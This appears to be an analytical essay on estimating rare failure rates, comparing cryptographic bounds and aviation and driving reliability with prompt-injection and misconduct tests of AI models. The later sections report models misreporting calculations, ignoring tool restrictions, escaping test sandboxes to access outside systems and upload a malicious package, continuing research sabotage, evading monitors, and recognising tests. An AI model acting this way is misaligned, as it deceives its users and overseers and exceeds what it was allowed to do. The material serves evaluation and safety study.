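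P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given that A is true.

Suppose P(X|A) is 2^-128, the chance of a serious flaw in the argument is 1%, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding and using the flaw if there is one. The first term is about 3 × 10^-39. The second is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, so the total is also about one in a thousand. Replacing 2^-128 with 2^-256 would not noticeably change the total.

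| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of a break if it is | Total chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, Bernstein's rate for designs that survived round 1 | 10% | 1 in 40 |
| 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 2^-64 | 2^-64 | 2^-127 |

The third row uses the numbers from Ord and colleagues' example, in which a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion and the reader should believe something closer to one in a million. The calculated 2^-128 makes up half the total only in the last row. That requires being sure enough of the argument to expect to be wrong about once in 18 billion billion similar cases.

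When a calculated probability is extremely small, doubt about the argument behind it pushes the total probability up, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt could just as well lower the figure as raise it.

The one-in-a-thousand figure measures someone's uncertainty about whether the security argument is sound, whereas 2^-128 is a probability over random choices the system makes afresh for each key. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore does not mean that an attacker will succeed against one message in every thousand. If the argument is sound, a million more attempts gain the attacker practically nothing, but if it has a flaw like the one in SIKE, every user is exposed at once. Weak RSA keys are closer to an ordinary failure rate, because some devices have them and others don't.

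The 10% is even harder to estimate than the 1%. After the attack on SIKE, anyone with a computer could recover keys. The weaknesses announced in December also showed that an assumption was false, but the companies that found them restricted access to the findings and told the government. The attack may also be expensive to run.

Physicists have faced the same problem with particle colliders. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one physicist described the chance that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster as below 10^-40, which is smaller than 2^-128. Ord and colleagues examine an earlier safety argument for another collider, which took about 30 steps and gave a bound of 2 × 10^-9 per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Other researchers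 did find a flaw, after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was below 10^-12 per year, so the original bound still held.

### What a conditional guarantee is worth

Reducing the first term of the formula below about 2^-20 is useful because it lets cryptographers ignore lucky guesses and concentrate on a short list of assumptions. Many systems rely on the same assumptions, so researchers have good reason to attack them in public, and each serious attack that fails is some evidence that the assumption is true. A test score for a trained model does not come with a comparable list of assumptions for researchers to attack.

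Moody argued that the evaluation process had worked, since SIKE was broken before NIST made it a standard. That is fair, although the attack came eleven years after the original proposal and less than a month after NIST advanced SIKE. Bernstein (2024), despite his criticism, can think of many more failures among algorithms selected without competitions. He adds that systematic studies of the security risks in different selection processes are surprisingly hard to find.

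AI may speed up this testing. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking cryptography, because the world is now moving to new algorithms. In the best case, he expects us to gain real confidence in the problems that survive. CIRG already counts Anthropic's lack of progress against unstructured lattices as meaningful evidence for their security. It also urges AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put in, so that outsiders can learn from failed attacks.

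Designers can also avoid depending on a single assumption. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. One widely used hybrid combines a 256-bit elliptic curve with ML-KEM, and an attacker has to break both to recover the key. If Valsorda is right about the curves, ML-KEM still protects connections that use this hybrid. Two assumptions that each have a 1% chance of being false have a 1 in 10,000 chance of both being false if they are independent, but a general advance in mathematics could weaken both.

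Public scrutiny is less effective for implementations, because thousands of manufacturers make their own mistakes and few outsiders examine each product. It also cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded, and Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more.

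## How often do current models fail?

In tests that Anthropic published in the second half of 2026, prompt injection attacks on its leading models succeeded at rates ranging from one in a thousand attempts to nine in ten. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something a model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against its user. The rates differed mostly because of who wrote the attacks and which safeguards were on.

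A program can often check whether a prompt injection worked. There are fewer measurements of how often models are dishonest or break rules without an attacker, and the results depend more on the judge.

### Four tests of Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports four tests of prompt injection. Newer Claude models exist, but Opus 5 is a useful main case because Anthropic tested it again, with different attacks and safeguards, for a later system card.

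One test uses a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. In each of its 28 scenarios, an agent, a model that can take actions with software tools, does a realistic job such as writing code or operating a computer. The planted instructions are meant to make it cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or spending money. The benchmark grew out of a public competition in which people attacked leading models. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model and were not adapted to Opus 5. With no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded at least once 2.0% of the time.

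Fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, so Anthropic also reports tests with adaptive attacks. It tested coding and the use of a computer through its graphical interface with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that refines its attacks on the test scenarios. In the coding test, Shade had refined its attacks against earlier models before it attacked Opus 5. Professional testers wrote the attacks for web browsing.

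Anthropic ran these three tests with and without its safeguards. The safeguards include probes, which scan what the agent reads and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In the browser test, Anthropic used auto mode, which combines the probes with a second program that blocks dangerous actions. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

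| Test | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Success rate without safeguards | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 scenarios |
| Computer use | 14 | 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario | 0.25% of attempts, 1 scenario |
| Browser | 129 | 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios | no successes |

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But Anthropic measured zero successful attacks only with auto mode on. Without any safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, although users of the product Anthropic used for the test always have at least the probes. Even with auto mode, zero successes in 129 scenarios would not rule out a true success rate of 2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns of its own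 alignment tests that the "absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### The same model, tested again

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports new results for Opus 5, and most are worse.

| Test of Opus 5 | July card | Later card |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
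| Coding, original attacker | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, original attacker, with probes | 0.18% | 0.39% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | no test | 90.93% |
| Coding, stronger attacker, with probes | no test | 18.21% |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the obvious reason is that the test had changed. It now had 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

The rise in the coding test has a different cause. For the later card, Anthropic left on a filter that passes dangerous cybersecurity requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is easier to fool with planted instructions, and it answered 57% of the requests in the Opus 5 test. Sonnet 5, another Claude model in the same test, passed on no requests, and its rate stayed at about 0.3%. So the filter, which guards against cybersecurity misuse, probably made the whole system more vulnerable to planted instructions. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters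 interact.

The jump to 90.93% comes from a new version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It broke all 40 scenarios at least once, even with the probes on. Anthropic considers this a stress test rather than a forecast, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they want to attack, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Those are good reasons not to treat 91% as the everyday risk. But the original attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, so the low July figure was largely due to that attacker's limits.

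Fable 5.1 did better against the stronger attacker, at 56.87% without probes and 12.80% with them. In the run without probes, every successful attack came from a request that the filter had passed to Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This is encouraging, but the filter decided which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so they may have been easier to resist than the rest.

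On the larger Gray Swan benchmark, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 1.0% of the time within 15. These rates come from 5 successes in 7,124 runs, or about one in 1,400. That is roughly 2^-10.5, close to the one-in-1,024 success rate that Galbraith called fatal to a cryptographic scheme. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent operated a computer screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and never when it used other tools.

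Other developers' models failed more often on this benchmark. The best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a failure rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. In the July version, Sol, the strongest variant of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, had a rate of 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15. The comparison is imperfect because the other developers' models ran as public services that may have had their own safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

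### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded independently with probability 3.1%, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.969^15, or about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The same calculation also overestimates the success rate in every test of Opus 5 in the July card.

| Model and test | Average rate per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
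|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The calculation fails because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. In the clearest example, the computer-use test, Shade made 2,800 attempts and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. Another 200 attempts per scenario would almost certainly break the weak one again, but might break none of the others.

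More generally, suppose there are m scenarios and an attempt in scenario i succeeds with probability p_i. After k independent attempts in each, the expected share of broken scenarios is

(1/m) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

For a given average of the p_i, this share is highest when all the p_i are equal, because extra attempts matter less in a scenario that the attacker would probably break anyway. The simple calculation assumes equal probabilities, so it gives an upper limit. The measured share falls further below that limit as the successes become more concentrated.

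The average rate of 0.54% understates the risk to someone whose own use of the model resembles the weak scenario. At that scenario's rate of 7.5% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 54% chance of succeeding within ten independent attempts, compared with 5% at the average rate. In the browser test without safeguards, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded. These successes all came from 11 scenarios, in which more than 40% of attempts succeeded.

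An average failure rate per attempt could mean a small risk in every scenario or a large risk in a few, so a developer who publishes only the average leaves out something a user needs to know. The number of broken scenarios helps to tell these apart, but it depends on how many attempts the testers made, so both numbers need to come with the attempt count.

### Have models improved?

Earlier models did much worse when they operated a computer through its screen. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the July card, Shade broke Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 computer-use scenarios and Opus 5 in one.

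The coding results do not show the same steady progress. Opus 4.6 had a rate of 0%, even after 200 attempts, but Anthropic later measured 7.03% for Opus 4.8 and 0.56% for Opus 5. Opus 4.8 may have been worse at resisting these attacks than its predecessor, but more likely the attacks had become stronger. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from an earlier test, so they are a poor basis for calculating a rate of improvement.

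Comparisons within one card are more reliable because the models faced the same scenarios. In computer use, the success rate per attempt fell from 7.14% for Opus 4.8 to 0.54% for Opus 5. This is a thirteenfold improvement, or a little under four bits on the cryptographic scale.

Long-term trends are hard to measure because testers replace a benchmark once models do well on it. Anthropic stopped reporting scores on an older Gray Swan benchmark because Claude models had been at or near the maximum score for several releases. The replacement is harder, so a newer model can have a higher failure rate on it than an older model had on the old test.

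A model can also improve on the published tests and get worse elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the new model is worse at resisting malicious instructions in text that users paste in. Someone who pastes in a supplier's email and asks for a summary could be more exposed than before, even though the model has become safer at reading web pages.

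### Harmful requests from the user

Sometimes the user is the attacker and asks for something harmful. Anthropic tested Opus 5 without extra safeguards on 61 malicious coding requests, such as requests to write malware, and ran each request ten times. Opus 5 failed to refuse in 11% of the runs. For the later card, Anthropic again used 61 malicious requests and ten runs of each, and Opus 5 failed to refuse in 16.4%. Because the same model's rate differed by about five percentage points between the two tests, a difference of a few points between two models means little. In a separate test of 112 harmful computer tasks, Opus 5 failed to refuse about 6% of the time.

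Failure rates can be much higher in long conversations than for single requests. Opus 5 gave no harmful answers to 300 election-related requests that broke Anthropic's rules. Anthropic then ran 120 conversations in which a simulated user started gently and gradually asked for more, and Opus 5 failed to respond appropriately in about 9% of them.

The gap between single messages and longer conversations is wider when the subject is suicide and self-harm. Anthropic rated 0.7% of Opus 5's replies to risky single messages as harmful, but found that the model failed to respond appropriately in 31% of longer conversations. That rate fell to 10% with the standing instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. "Appropriate" is a stricter standard than "harmless", so part of the gap comes from the scoring. A product built on the model without similar instructions would have a failure rate closer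 to 31% than to 10%.

### Dishonest and unauthorised conduct

The lowest rates in the Opus 5 card are for misconduct without an attacker. Anthropic used an automated system to monitor the model's work inside the company, including some test runs. The system found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single model outputs) it checked. It also found misleading accounts of how the model had reached an answer in fewer than 0.01% of completions, counting only cases at least as serious as an example in the card.

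In that example, Opus 5 had to answer a multiple-choice accounting question. It calculated 3,300, which was not among the options, and picked the option it guessed was in the answer key. It then left out the details that would have revealed the mismatch and presented the choice as the result of a calculation. In another case, the model had instructions not to fetch web addresses with a command-line tool. It did so anyway, after reasoning that the rule could not be meant literally, and did not tell the user. An earlier version of the model tried common passwords after a test had accidentally logged it out of a service.

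A rate of 0.01% is one in 10,000, but it is not directly comparable with the attack figures. The monitor checked ordinary work, most of which probably gave the model little reason to break a rule, and it counted only the misconduct it could detect. An agent may also produce many completions during one task. If misconduct occurred in exactly 0.01% of completions and a task took 200 completions, about 2% of tasks would include at least one case.

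Tests that focus on one kind of dishonesty can produce much higher rates. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, cites the system card for Claude Fable 5, which gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. At 4.6%, the judge's mistakes could be a substantial part of the total. The blog also reports that, in a test of covert sabotage, a monitor that could read the model's written reasoning caught all the sabotage, but missed 9.2% when the model stopped writing its reasoning out. The sabotage figures measure how well the monitor works, not how often the model would attempt sabotage unprompted.

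The Opus 5 card describes some failures without giving a rate. Anthropic used AI summaries to examine more than a million of the model's training transcripts and found "a surprising number of cases" in which it answered confidently despite being unsure. The company also used another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a draft of the card's alignment section with internal records. Mythos 5 flagged the draft as understating how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them, and Anthropic revised the section.

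Less than a week after the Opus 5 card, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. In each incident, a Claude model taking a hacking test reached the real internet and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. Anthropic had reviewed its test records after OpenAI disclosed that several OpenAI models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

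In a later assessment, Anthropic writes that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and took harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of their task. It had described both problems in earlier system cards, but considers these cases more serious. It is most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. A per-completion failure rate would count that upload the same as fetching a web page with the wrong tool, so nobody can estimate the likely harm from the rate alone.

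## What can a test with few or no failures prove?

A test without failures shows that the failure rate is probably below some limit, which depends mainly on the number of trials. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes all n trials is (1 − p)^n. A system with a 1% failure rate passes all 100 trials 37% of the time, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. It passes all 300 trials only 5% of the time.

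### The rule of three

Testers usually want 95% confidence. They look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Solving for p gives the upper confidence bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

Two large tests of Claude models in 2026 ended without a failure. In one, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents with planted instructions. According to Willison, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. Fernando Irarrázaval (2026) describes the other test in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*. He gave an email assistant running on Opus 4.6 a file of secrets and invited the public to extract them by email. Willison reports that the total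 later reached 6,000 attempts and that nobody got the secrets.

| Test | Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in a browser, with auto mode | 129 scenarios | 2.3% |
| Opus 5, harmful election requests | 300 requests | 1.0% |
| Claude coding agents, with auto mode | 720 attempts | 0.42% |
| Email assistant running Opus 4.6 | 6,000 attempts | 0.05% |

By the same rule, it takes about 3 million clean trials to show that a failure rate is below one in a million, 3 billion to show that it is below 10^-9, and about 10^39 to show that it is below 2^-128.

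A system whose true rate is exactly at the bound would still pass one test in twenty, so a developer who runs many tests should expect a few misleading ones. For 99.9% confidence, the 3 becomes 6.9, so the tester needs only a little over twice as many trials.

If a test finds failures, the upper bound is the failure rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. Statisticians call this an exact binomial bound. When failures are rare, it is about 4.7/n after one failure in n samples, 6.3/n after two and 10.5/n after five. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Opus 5 records of work in which a model had already begun to sabotage AI safety research, and checked whether it would continue the sabotage. According to Anthropic, it actively did so in 2 of 1,482 samples, which gives a measured rate of 0.13% and an upper bound of 0.42%.

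A reported failure rate of 0% means little without the number of cases tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Zero failures in 50 cases would give an upper bound of 5.8% on the true failure rate, and zero in 1,000 would give 0.3%. But even ten cases without a failure would be good evidence of an improvement, because a model with a 48% failure rate would pass all ten only about 0.1% of the time.

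Measuring a small failure rate takes far more trials than seeing one failure. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) study how often models reproduce passages from their training data in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. If a model reproduces a passage 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They estimate that measuring a 0.1% rate reliably takes about 100,000 samples, unless the tester has a more efficient method.

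### Repeated attempts at the same scenario

The 0.42% bound assumes 720 independent trials, but Trajectory Labs had only 72 scenarios, so 720 attempts means ten per scenario. Suppose attacks always succeed in 4% of the situations an agent could meet and never succeed in the rest. A random choice of 72 scenarios would miss all the vulnerable situations about 5% of the time, no matter how many times each scenario was run. In that extreme case, the effective number of trials is 72, and the bound is 4.1%.

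Most cases lie somewhere between 72 and 720. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of attempts per scenario. The correlation ρ is 0 if the scenario makes no difference to the outcome and 1 if it decides the outcome completely.

In the July browser test of Opus 5 without safeguards, all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, which makes ρ about 0.4. With the same correlation, the 720 attempts would count as about 157 independent ones, and the bound would be 1.9%. The correlation with auto mode on could be quite different, and we can't estimate it from a test with no successes.

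The email challenge has the same problem. In the first three days, Irarrázaval received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, one of whom sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each of the roughly 2,000 eventual participants counts as one trial, the bound rises from 0.05% to 0.15%. Even that is too optimistic, because many people think of the same tricks. The assistant also kept notes in a memory, so earlier attacks could affect how it handled later ones.

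A tester who can do 720 runs will therefore learn more about new situations from running 720 different scenarios once each than from running 72 scenarios ten times each, but writing the extra scenarios takes work.

### A billion hours of flight software

Engineers faced these limits long before language models. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour, which is itself a policy choice. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this requirement takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

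*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10^-9 on a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a tester running one machine would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 machines, the average wait would still be 114 years.

They also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target. Finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs per second.

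Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

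Language models are easier to test in bulk because one trial can be much shorter than a flight. The email challenge cost about $500 in model usage, or 8 cents per attempt. At that price, 3 million attempts would cost $250,000 and 3 billion would cost $250 million, which a large AI company could afford. The 10^39 attempts needed to test for a failure probability of 2^-128 would cost nearly 10^38 dollars.

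### What prior belief adds

The rule of three uses only the test result, but people usually know something else about a system. Bayesian statistics combines that knowledge with the test result. The observer starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after seeing the result.

Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with almost no prior opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must therefore first see the system run for that many hours without a failure.

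An observer who starts out more confident can use a shorter test, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. In their example, the observer wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, after testing it for only a thousand. Under one prior that gives those odds, the observer already put the chance at 46% before the test, so a thousand hours without a failure added only four percentage points.

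The retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) argues that good engineering practice is evidence that software has no faults at all, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. A prior that allows for perfection greatly changes the prediction. Suppose an observer gives some probability to an agent being perfect and otherwise considers every failure rate equally likely. If the 720 attempts were independent, the observer would expect the next attack to succeed with the following probability.

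| Prior probability that the agent is perfect | Chance that the next attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 722 |
| 1% | about 1 in 6,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 520,000 |

All three rows use the same test result, but an observer with a prior of 50% ends up with a failure estimate more than 700 times lower than one with a prior of zero. An argument between them would therefore be about the prior.

For prompt injection, a prior of 50% seems hard to defend because Opus 5 does follow planted instructions when its safeguards are off. Cryptographers can justify much stronger priors with mathematical arguments and years of failed attacks.

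### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are learned systems that companies have tested on a very large scale. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. The American rate was 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars, because an estimate that precise requires nearly a hundred deaths.

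Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. At the death rate in the RAND report, we would expect one or two deaths over that distance, with about a one in four chance of none. The mileage was therefore too small to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so they are easier to measure. Waymo reported about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than it would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. This makes a lower death rate likely, though the rare crashes that kill people may have different causes from the ones that injure them.

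A driving record also applies only to the version of the software that was driving. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and that a bad fix can make a program worse without limit. They see no way to be confident in the fix except to run the program for a long time again. AI developers often replace the whole model within months, and the new one can be worse in some respects, as Opus 5.5 was with pasted text.

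### Tests that differ from real use

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were then whether the test was set up correctly and whether anyone could trust the grading, and running more trials does not help with either.

A bound applies only to inputs that resemble the test inputs. In the email challenge, most people made a single attempt and did not build on the assistant's replies. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the assistant is more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Some of the 6,000 attempts also tested very little, because after a few hundred attacks the assistant began to skip emails that looked like earlier ones. Irarrázaval had to restart it several times.

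The assistant's instructions also named the secret file and told the assistant never to reveal its contents, but an ordinary user cannot list everything an attacker might want. A real inbox contains mostly legitimate requests, which the assistant has to follow without following the rare malicious one.

Willison was impressed by the result but advises against using such an assistant where an attack could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed. The same objection applies to the 0 of 720 result. Within weeks of its publication, a security researcher published an attack that got past auto mode.

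### Failures that the grader misses

A tester can correct a grader's false alarms by checking the flagged responses by hand. Missed failures are harder to correct, because finding them would mean rereading thousands of responses that passed. If the grader catches only a fraction h of real failures, the bound after a clean test rises from 3/n to 3/(h × n).

People can be poor graders too. In a study that Willison describes, 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that regularly asked for permission to run commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions. If the graders of a 720-trial test missed failures as often as those testers missed the dangerous command, the bound would rise from 0.42% to about 3%.

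A developer can measure h by giving the grader examples of known failures. If the grader catches all 29 of 29 examples, the developer can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of failures like them. But somebody has already noticed these failures, and the ones that graders miss may look different.

How much this matters depends on the property being tested. In the email challenge, a successful attacker would have had the secret as proof, so missed failures were probably rare. Deception is much harder to grade, because a successful deceptive answer looks like an honest one.

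### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it can tell it is being tested. Around the 500th email, Irarrázaval's assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. This was not hard to guess, since people had written to congratulate it on reaching the top of the website Hacker News.

AISI looked for this behaviour in its sabotage tests of Opus 5, whose results Anthropic published in the model's system card. The model mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of runs where it started from scratch and 2.8% of runs where it continued another model's sabotage. AISI says these rates are low mainly because it had made its test environments more realistic.

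But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI also showed models pairs of records, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was real. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for the older Opus 4.7. Models may do this less when no one asks them to.

There is some evidence that models think about graders without writing it down. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short English descriptions, mainly on an early version of Opus 5. In one case, the model was checking expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced phrases such as "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then gave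 the double-counted total in its final answer without mentioning the overlap. The tool's descriptions are only an interpretation of the model's activity, but here they fit what the model did.

AISI concludes that it cannot be confident that good results in its tests represent how the model behaves in real use. A model that recognises a test may still behave as well elsewhere, and Opus 5 may well refuse to sabotage research in both settings, but the test results can't show whether it does. Suppose a model recognises 90% of 720 independent tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 72 tests provide evidence about its conduct when it believes the situation is real, so if there are no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation is 4.1% instead of 0.42%. If the model recognises every test, there is no bound, however many trials the developer runs.

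## Can failure rates too small to observe be estimated?

Researchers can estimate some failure rates that plain sampling would miss. The smallest are about 10^-9 for small networks that output a single word and about 10^-5 for ordinary language models. Any such estimate still needs information about failures, which researchers get by producing failures on purpose, measuring how the failure rate changes as conditions get worse, or examining the calculations inside the network.

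### Importance sampling

Suppose one request in 10,000 to a chatbot is in a certain rare language, and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of requests in that language and to no others. Its failure rate is then 0.02 × 0.0001 = 2 × 10^-6, and a tester who samples 1,000 requests has a 0.2% chance of seeing a failure.

A tester who suspects that the language causes failures can write half of the 1,000 requests in it, and about 10 of those 500 will fail. This makes the language 5,000 times as common as in real use, so each failure should count as only 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 10 / 5,000 / 1,000 = 2 × 10^-6, which matches the true rate.

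Statisticians call this importance sampling. If p(x) is the probability of input x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the test, then

P(failure) = the average, over inputs x drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x fails and 0 if it doesn't.

The estimate is right on average as long as q gives every input that can fail some chance of being sampled, but a single test can be far off. Suppose the chatbot also fails on one in 100,000 requests in other languages, so the true rate is 1.2 × 10^-5. The test includes only 500 such requests, and there is a 99.5% chance that none fails. The tester would then report about 2 × 10^-6, which is six times too low, and see no sign of a problem. If one did fail, it would count as two failures and raise the estimate to about 0.2%, more than 150 times too high.

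The hard part is therefore finding where the failures are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) automates this search on school maths problems. It uses templates with names and numbers to fill in, each with about 100,000 versions. At first every version is equally likely. After each batch, the program makes the names and numbers from wrongly answered problems more likely, and it repeats this ten times. It also mixes in some of the original distribution so that every version can still come up.

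Importance sampling works well when a model's mistakes are concentrated in certain versions of a problem. In one template about juggling balls, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue. In another template, 81% of the failures of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved the number 35. For that template, plain sampling needed 156 times as many runs as importance sampling for an equally precise estimate. Most other reductions in runs were much smaller, and there was almost none on a template where Gemini failed 2.59% of the time.

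Kim and colleagues checked the method against plain sampling with up to a million draws, reusing stored answers to save money. They report savings only for settings in which the method's 99% confidence intervals contained the right answer about 99% of the time, which can be checked only if the right answer is already known.

"Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or a failure rate of 10^-5, but most of the rates the study measures precisely are higher. On one template, for example, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and the math model Qwen2.5-Math failed 0.0614% of the time. Where a million draws produced no failures, the study gives only an upper bound of 5.3 × 10^-6.

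Importance sampling can also estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues created unsafe versions of a model that produce harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4 from 500 samples, while 500 plain samples would have a 5% chance of including any failures.

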